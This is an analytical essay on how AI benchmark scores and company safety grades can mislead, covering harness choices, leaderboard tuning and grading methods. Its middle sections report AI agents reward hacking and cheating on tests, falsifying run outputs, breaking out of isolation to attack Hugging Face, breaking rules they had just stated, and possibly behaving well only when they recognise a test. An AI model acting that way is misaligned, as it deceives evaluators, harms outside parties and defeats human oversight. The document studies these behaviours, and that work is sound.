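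When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, it said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the Arena (quoted in Willison). This put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The downloadable version was a different model. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and emojis, and took this as a sign that Meta had tuned it for the leaderboard.

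Neither Meta nor LMArena published the other variants' scores, so outsiders can't tell how much this tuning or the choice among 27 variants added to the score. The downloadable model was respectable by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models on Epoch's Capabilities Index at the time of release.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that the leaderboard's rules did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to people, and changed its rules. The 1417 may well have been an accurate measure of what voters thought of the experimental version. It misled readers because Meta used it to advertise another model.

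### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Test conditions can matter more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. The model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model under different test conditions, 62.7% and 99.9%.

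The two harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, and it summarises the history when the history gets too long (a process called compaction). ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

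| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It was also cheaper to run with the Provider Adapter at every level of reasoning effort.

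OpenAI had already argued for these memory features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness used to discard a model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI points out that its own products use both settings. On this view, the official harness understated what the model could do, and correcting that would not be gaming.

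The Standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model can do with the memory features its own maker designed for it, which matters more to a customer who will use those features. But to know whether Astra is better than a competitor's model, a customer would also need to see the competitor's results with its own best harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

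Many readers saw Astra's 99.9% next to a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it published this comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. So of the 92 points between the two published scores, 55 reflect the difference between the models under equal conditions, and the other 37 come from changing the harness and the effort setting.

According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and the FrontierMath score for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called this "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel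 AI gave Fortune a more innocent explanation, that the model version, harness and grading often keep changing until the last hours before a launch. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, which fits his explanation better, but most favoured OpenAI. Chen suggested that companies should say what they changed whenever they revise a figure, which would let readers tell a corrected error from a lucky rerun.

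### When rankings survive and when they don't

Inflated scores can still rank models in the right order. The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the objects in photographs. After researchers had competed on the same test images for years, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, now called ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Scores fell, but the ranking largely held. On one version of the new test, the eleven best models each lost between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points, and none moved by more than one place.

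Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) raises the puzzle of how benchmarks could be so flawed and still drive progress. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks, argues that rankings can remain valid after the scores have stopped being accurate. This would help explain the progress, because a researcher choosing between two methods needs to know only which one is better.

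As with the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whether inflated scores still rank models correctly depends on how evenly the inflation is spread. The scores rank two models correctly as long as the difference in their inflation is smaller than the difference in their quality.

On ImageNet the inflation was probably similar for everyone, because most competitors trained on the same published images and did not train on the test images. Today each company chooses its own training data and usually keeps it secret. GSM1k found drops of up to 8% for some models and almost none for others, a difference large enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found similarly uneven leakage, but in a smaller comparison from the same work, two models kept their order on altered versions of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%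 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%, though some of that fall may be because the altered tasks were harder.

Developers also differ in how much private testing they do and which harness they choose. One company may test 27 variants privately while another tests one. To remedy unequal preparation, Hardt and two colleagues gave every model the same practice before a test. This works for models that outsiders can download and train, but not for those that companies keep private.

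A hospital can use a correct ranking to find out which of two models makes fewer mistakes, but it needs accurate scores to judge whether either makes few enough to use.

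## When the AI system itself games the test

In the cases so far, people raised the scores. An AI system can also raise its own score during a test, for instance by looking up an answer it was supposed to work out. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring rule without doing the task as intended. Ordinary training can produce this behavior even if the developer doesn't want it.

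### How training produces shortcuts

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models programming and other skills. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, usually by checking only the result, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. As Reiter explains in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, this kind of learning system doesn't distinguish between solving a problem and what people would call cheating.

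Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 2% of the time and a shortcut succeeds 80% of the time. If the model tries the shortcut in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the shortcut produces 40 passes and the 950 honest attempts produce 19. About two thirds of the rewarded attempts are shortcuts, so training makes shortcuts more common. The effect is weaker on easy tasks, where honest attempts succeed nearly as often as shortcuts.

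Models can keep taking shortcuts when they are tested. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks from 2025, uses faulty checks that no honest solution can pass, so a model can pass only by taking a shortcut. According to Reiter, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, at 76%.

People disagree about whether to call this cheating if nobody told the model the rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, argues in its *Background* that a measurement's validity depends only on whether the solution defeats what the evaluator meant to test, whatever the model understood. CAISI adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that stick to the intended task.

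### An agent that passed without solving anything

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how far shortcuts could raise scores on eight well-known benchmarks for agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They built an agent to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), it scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving a single task. The researchers blame poor separation between the system under test and the software that scores it.

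The audit doesn't show that any published score is wrong, because a benchmark with such a weakness still gives accurate scores if none of the tested models exploits it. How often models exploit such weaknesses varies widely with the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and in over 30% on another.

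### Dreadnode's 1,518 runs

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode measured the frequency themselves. They used 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a benchmark in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a secret string. The tasks come from past competitions, and solutions to such tasks are often online. The agents had web access.

Each of 22 models attempted every task once under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The standard version told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the answer. The severe version listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked the record of every run, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

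| Instructions | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Pass rate | Share of passes that involved cheating | Pass rate without those passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 41.5% | 37.1% (78 of 210) | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 14.7% (30 of 204) | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 5.9% (11 of 185) | 34.4% |

The standard row covers 21 models, because one model mostly stopped without attempting the tasks.

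The baseline score was 41.5%, or 26.1% if every pass that involved cheating counts as a failure. That 15-point gap may overstate how much cheating raised the score, because a model that looked up a solution might have been able to find it unaided. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks at baseline, only 8 of them without cheating, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated 2.4 times. Under the standard instructions, however, it passed 20 tasks, and the checkers found no cheating in any of them. GPT-5.4, their most extreme case, went from 2 passes without cheating at baseline to 9 under the standard instructions.

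If the clean pass rates under the two stricter instructions are closer to the models' real ability, cheating raised the average baseline score by about 5 to 7 points. This assumes the instructions stopped models from cheating and did not just make the cheating harder to detect.

Of the 167 baseline runs that involved cheating, 161 included web searches, which the baseline instructions allowed, so many models may have been using a permitted tool. Under the severe instructions, runs with such searches fell to 25, but runs in which a model probed the test's software for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating. In seven runs under the severe instructions, the model mentioned the rule before breaking it.

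Results for single models are less certain because each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's result can vary by about four tasks out of 23 by chance. In a shorter account, also titled *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) says that the instructions backfired and increased cheating in four models. In the full paper, Kouremetis and colleagues treat such increases as indistinguishable from noise.

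### Why NIST found 0.3%

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported successful cheating in 0.3% of their Cybench runs. Dreadnode's 37.1% is not directly comparable because it is a share of passes, not of all runs. The 78 passes counted in that figure are 15.4% of Dreadnode's 506 baseline runs.

That is still about fifty times NIST's figure, and several other differences probably contribute:

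- NIST counted a run only if cheating produced the solution. Dreadnode counted any pass in which the model had tried to cheat, even if the attempt didn't help.
- NIST searched old records, many of them from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI found only four successful cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.
- Dreadnode gave its agents a web search tool. CAISI's agents reached the internet through general programming tools, which takes more initiative.
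- Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may include default instructions that already discourage cheating.

NIST also calls its figure a lower bound, and CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Dreadnode's 33.0% includes failed attempts, so it isn't comparable with the 0.3%. The Meerkat audit, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. That figure is easier to compare with the 37.1% because both count passes.

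The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on its own cybersecurity tasks, which explicitly limit what a model may do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined attempted to cheat. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Dreadnode's study, the same model attempted to cheat on 56.5% of tasks at baseline, 30.4% under the standard instructions and 8.7% under the severe ones. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on the test and its instructions, just as its score depends on its harness.

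### What CheatBench counts as cheating

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless gives each model an overall cheating rate. The benchmark, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, covers ten categories of task, from mathematical research to board games. The rates for nine agents range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* calls these rates each model's "cheat probability" and describes Opus 5.5 as the most trustworthy.

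In nearly every CheatBench category, the researchers planted a clue that leads to forbidden help, such as another candidate's work. Grok 4.7's 78% cheating rate on the test therefore doesn't show how often it cheats on ordinary jobs. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but following it usually does, even if the model never uses what it finds. In some environments, a failed attempt also counts.

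Many of the rules are implied. For example, a model may learn that an interviewer will assess its writing, but no instruction forbids it from reading a rival's entry. Phan and colleagues argue that people don't list every forbidden act in real life, and that spelling out the rules would test whether a model follows instructions rather than whether it works honestly.

Models also can't pass honestly in some of the environments. The checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejects the correct number of pieces, and the checker for protein designs accepts only sequences that the researchers planted. The rates therefore partly measure what models do when they have failed repeatedly and an answer is easy to find. That is useful to know, but most jobs don't put models in that situation.

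Cheating rates also vary widely between the categories that make up the average. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 100% of the office-work tasks and 2% of the board games. Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the maths tasks, which account for more than half of its overall figure. One of the ten categories, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion or financial interest, rather than how often it cheats.

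Small changes in the set-up can shift results by more than most models differ from one another. Adding the instruction "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" cut GPT-6 Astra's overall rate from 47% to 4% and Fable 5.1's from 46% to 16%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 75% to 80%. In a six-model comparison that excluded sycophancy, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest rate (42%) when each model ran in its own maker's harness, but the highest (97%) in a general-purpose harness.

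Astra may have fallen to 4% because it didn't treat the implied rule as a rule until somebody stated it, or because the reminder signalled that somebody was checking. A misunderstanding can't explain every case, though. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs and then opened the file in its next action.

It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came across fewer of the planted clues than three newer ones and followed fewer of those they found. But Dreadnode and AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter a great deal. Phan and colleagues compared too few models to separate the effect of age from that of training.

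### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Reward hacking can leave testers without a usable score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness, and the estimate depended on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

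A simplified example shows why. Suppose that in ten runs on 16-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three.

1. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%.
2. If cheating counts as success, it is 7 out of 10, or 70%.
3. If testers discard the runs with cheating, it is 3 out of 6, or 50%.

Fitting METR's curve to this one point, with a steepness of 0.6 as in the earlier example, gives a horizon of 6, 43 or 16 hours.

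For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's usual method of counting cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs where the model cheated gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as the result for the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

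Each method makes an assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it would always have failed, but Dreadnode's results for Opus 4.8 suggest that models sometimes cheat on tasks they can do. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the rest, which is probably too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. The 270-hour figure treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. The 11.3-hour figure is the least likely to overstate the model's ability, but even that could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

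METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A month later, reward hacking caused harm outside a test. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

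METR concluded that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that this was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, and that they wanted to trick the program or tamper with it. Some agents also wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to other systems. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

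By then the agents could already produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it, so they also looked for ways to make a shortcut look like honest work. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they had. More than 7% of the run records that METR examined contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. These were all small experiments, but Dreadnode, NIST and AISI rely on such records to detect cheating.

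The findings about motive are somewhat uncertain. The records were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from its data. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why it acted. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training.

Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible by mistake. AISI's most striking case also began with such a task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test whose original instructions asked the model to beat the best chess programs, which no model can do through its own play. After they replaced that instruction with one about playing against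 "other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero. So faulty tasks can lower scores and also lead models to look for another way to pass.

### Evaluation awareness

A system can also distort a test by behaving well only during the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. This awareness is harmless by itself, but a model that recognises tests can behave differently in them.

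Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known parallel. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software that detected the standard emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas training could produce the same pattern in an AI system without anyone intending it, if the model gets better scores by behaving well whenever it detects a check. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade the programs that monitor them.

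The effect on a safety score depends on how often the model recognises the test. If it does so in a share a of the runs, and behaves badly at rate r when it recognises the test and at rate u when it doesn't, the test measures

a·r + (1 − a)·u

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise, and recognises 80% of test runs. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%, but the rate in real use is 10%, provided the model doesn't mistake real use for a test. If a later version recognises 99% of test runs, the measured rate falls to 0.1% even though the model is no safer.

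CheatBench found no sign of this pattern. Models cheated in 74.6% of the runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62.3% of the other runs. This doesn't show that awareness has no effect, because an obvious temptation may cause both suspicion and cheating. The comparison also misses any suspicion that a model doesn't express. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and that when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half of the time.

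Bad results on a safety test are therefore easier to interpret than good ones. A model that cheats in a test is at least capable of cheating, but one that doesn't may be honest or may have recognised the test. METR found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious ones. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that ordinary tests before release can't determine whether they have, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

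## How AI companies are graded on safety

When a model behaves well in a safety test, outsiders can't be sure whether it is safe or has recognised the test. They can judge this better if they know how the developer trains and monitors its models and how it responds to bad test results. Several organisations therefore grade the companies, using published documents and the companies' answers to questions.

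### What outsiders can see

A good safety grade could mean that a company has sound policies, that its staff follow them, that they feel free to object, that being careful doesn't put the company at a disadvantage, or that its products rarely hurt anyone. Outsiders have only limited evidence about each of these.

| Quality | What outsiders can see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Stated policy | Published safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies | Internal rules and exceptions |
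| Practice | Test results the company publishes, reports by outside testers | Unpublished tests, how well the company protects its models from theft |
| Culture | Resignations, leaks, disputes with former staff | Concerns that nobody dared to raise |
| Incentives | Legal structure, investors, sources of revenue | Targets and pressure from managers |
| Outcomes | Lawsuits, reported incidents | Near misses, and disasters that have not happened yet |

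A company's rating on whistleblowing can depend on whether the rater looks at its written policy or at how it treats critics. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, describes Meta's scores for the quality of its whistleblowing policy as reasonable. But Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

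A company's incentives can also differ from its practice. A company whose only business is AI may test its models more carefully than a division of a large technology firm does, yet have a stronger reason to drop the tests when a competitor gets ahead.

Outcomes provide little evidence about the risk of rare disasters, because no company has a record of those yet. They also depend on how many customers a company has, so a chatbot with a hundred times as many users will probably attract more lawsuits even if it is somewhat safer.

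### How the Institute arrives at a grade

The Index published in July 2026 is the fourth edition. The Future of Life Institute still lists it among its recent projects, and no later edition had appeared by early October. The Institute produces the grades in five steps:

1. Its staff choose the indicators, 37 of them in six domains. Thirty-five come from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover safety incidents and military use.
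2. They collect evidence, in this case up to 3 June 2026. Most of it is public: company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. They also send each company a survey of 35 questions, which five of the nine companies answered.
3. They arrange the evidence in grading sheets, which describe what each letter means. In the domain on safety frameworks, for example, a C means a basic framework without clear thresholds or details of governance.
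4. Seven outside experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the sheets. Each gives every company one letter per domain, but only in the domains that match their expertise. The Institute sets no weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides how much an indicator matters.
5. The Institute converts the letters into numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, B− is 2.7, C+ is 2.3, and so on down to 0 for F). It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains.

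The table compares the overall results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The last column is recalculated from the six domain letter grades that the Institute published for each company in July.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Average of the July letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.10 |
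| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | 0.68 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | 0.23 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | 0.12 |

Anthropic's domain grades were C+, B−, B−, D+, B and B+, which average 2.55, or 0.11 below its reported score of 2.66. All nine companies' reported scores are higher than the average of their letter grades, probably because the Institute rounds each domain down to a letter but averages the unrounded numbers. For example, if three reviewers give a B, a B− and a C+, their average is 2.67, which is closest to a B− but rounds down to a C+. The overall grades follow the same pattern. Anthropic's 2.66 is just below a B− and appears as a C+, and xAI's 0.65 is just below a D− and appears as an F.

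Rounding down can also make a tiny change look like a meaningful one. OpenAI went from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The report's table lists OpenAI's grade as a C, but its text lists it as a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

xAI's fall of 0.52 is much larger, and its letter dropped in four of the six domains. Even so, not all of it need reflect worse conduct. xAI did not answer the survey this time, and that both counts against it directly and leaves reviewers with less evidence. The panel and the list of indicators also changed slightly between editions.

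### Do the weights matter?

Averaging the domains treats them as equally important, and a reader who worries mainly about human extinction may disagree. The existential safety domain covers how well a company is prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Here is how the top three fare, calculated from their letter grades, if that domain counts double or not at all.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
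|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| **Average, equal weights** | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| **Existential safety counts double** | 2.37 | 1.99 | 1.81 |
| **Existential safety left out** | 2.80 | 2.26 | 2.14 |

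The order stays the same, and no set of weights could reverse it on these letter grades, because Anthropic does at least as well as OpenAI in every domain, and OpenAI does at least as well as Google DeepMind. But the Institute's unrounded scores put OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic in risk assessment, so an overall grade based almost entirely on that domain would put OpenAI first. The overall letter grades are more sensitive to the weights. Without existential safety, Anthropic would get a B−.

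Lower in the ranking, small differences in score can change the order. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points, even though Alibaba Cloud's letter grades are at least as good in every domain and better in one. Only the unrounded domain scores can explain this, and the Institute doesn't publish them.

Nobody outside the Institute can calculate how reliable the grades are, because it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. As a rough estimate, if five reviewers graded each domain, their grades for a company had a standard deviation of 0.5, and their errors were independent, each domain score would have a standard error of 0.5/√5, or 0.22. The average of six domains would have a standard error of 0.09, and the gap between two companies' averages would have one of about 0.13. On these assumptions, OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind is about two standard errors, and Z.ai's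 lead over Alibaba Cloud is too small to distinguish from error. The error would be larger if some reviewers were too generous to a particular company in every domain.

Publishing the grades without names would let readers check these assumptions. The Institute doesn't explain why it keeps the grades secret, but one plausible reason is that some reviewers would otherwise be less frank about companies that fund or employ people in their field.

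Letting reviewers choose the weights draws on their expert judgement, but the Institute acknowledges that it can also make their grades less consistent. For example, the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all dropped earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral also seek defence contracts. The reviewers may have had good reasons to single out Anthropic, such as a reported link between its model and a strike on a school. But a company's grade shouldn't depend on whether a reviewer happened to think of an issue that also applies to its competitors.

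### Disclosure, safety and culture

It is unclear whether the grades measure safety. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Anthropic, for instance, reported in the survey that it had substantially implemented its safety framework. A reviewer can check that the framework exists but not whether engineers follow it.

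Companies also decide what to disclose, so a low grade may mean that a company does little safety work or that it doesn't publish what it does. The Institute designed its indicators around this constraint. For example, it would like to know how well companies protect their models from theft, but they rarely publish that, so it looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This substitution is reasonable, but it makes the grade more a measure of openness and less one of safety, so a careful but secretive company would do badly.

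Mistral and Z.ai both signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that include publishing a safety framework, but neither has published one. Z.ai got a D− for safety frameworks and Mistral an F. Meta published a more detailed framework but got only a C−, partly because the framework gives the board no power over decisions to release a model.

However, all four indicators in that domain assess the contents of the documents. Anthropic's grade there rose from C+ to B− between the two editions, even though it had meanwhile withdrawn a pledge to pause, which one reviewer thought had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The grade may still be right, since the new framework is more detailed and provides for outside reviews, but it does not measure how firmly Anthropic will hold back. The Institute itself concludes from the conduct of several companies that stated commitments are "an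 unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

Safety culture is even harder to measure. The Institute admits that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue it. One of its indicators is whether staff can raise concerns. It says good evidence would be an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff say they can speak up about safety without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. The evidence it lists for the nine companies is mostly press reports about disputes, leaks and dismissals. It found none for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, all of which got an F for governance. Some reviewers concluded that there was not much to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. The lack of reports could mean that staff are content, that they are afraid, or that journalists haven't looked.

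The three Chinese companies are also difficult to grade because American companies often make voluntary promises, whereas China relies more on regulations and official standards. The Institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules so that they wouldn't mistake a lack of promises for a lack of safeguards. This helps, but it also makes it less clear what the grade measures. According to the Institute, Z.ai's rating mostly reflects the regulations it operates under, not its own leadership on safety. Another indicator records whether companies reported to a scheme run by the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. The Institute notes China's absence beside the Chinese companies' entries but leaves reviewers to decide how to treat it.

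In the domain on current harms, four of the nine indicators are sets of safety benchmarks, so the benchmarks' faults affect the grade, including the poor agreement that Desai and colleagues found between them. Reviewers also pointed out that systems with good benchmark results still cause serious harm in use, and they lowered some companies' grades because of lawsuits over suicides. The grades use evidence only up to 3 June, so they do not reflect the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July.

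### Points for answering the survey

Two indicators in the information-sharing domain have little to do with how a company builds its models. One is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 open letter that the Institute itself organised. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

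The Institute has an argument for each. The survey asks about matters that companies rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing rules and their ties to outside testers, and the Institute publishes the answers. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the previous edition, called the participation of five leading companies a win for transparency. The claim has some merit, since Google DeepMind shared its internal whistleblowing policy through the survey. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely before outsiders finished testing it, and the Institute then criticised the company for this. A company that stays silent avoids that kind of criticism, so some reward for answering helps offset the risk of being candid.

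The Institute argues that publicly endorsing the letter commits people to restraint and strengthens a norm of caution, especially if they lead a company. But the letter states a position on policy, and somebody can run a careful company while believing that a ban would be unworkable or would leave the field to less careful developers. Signing also requires little of the signer as long as no ban is expected. An indicator like this measures agreement with the grader, and it gives companies that dislike the Institute's politics a reason to dismiss the other 36 indicators.

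The survey and letter indicators probably have little effect on the grades. If a reviewer weighs the domain's ten indicators equally, each makes up a sixtieth of the overall grade, so going from F to A on one adds 0.07 points, and doing so on both could add 0.13. That is less than half of OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind, and both companies answered the survey while no leader of either signed the letter. But Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the letter, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. These two indicators alone could account for Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud.

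The Institute could avoid the objection by reporting both facts next to the grades without counting them. Reviewers would still see whatever the survey revealed.

Other points are also easy to earn. On its website, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways companies can improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of these, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, could take a few weeks. Others are harder than that description suggests. OpenAI, for example, would have to take away its leaders' power to overrule the company's safety advisers.

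### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, produces a narrower rating that covers companies' published safety frameworks. The rating assesses how the company identifies risks, how it turns them into measurable thresholds, how it reduces them, and who is responsible. The latest update is from July 2026.

A rater who looks only at documents can be precise. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while one of Anthropic's frameworks includes harm starting at 50 deaths or a billion dollars. Two raters should be able to agree that Anthropic's definition covers more cases. But neither can tell from the text which company would act sooner, so a SaferAI rating is much weaker evidence about a company than about the quality of its plan.

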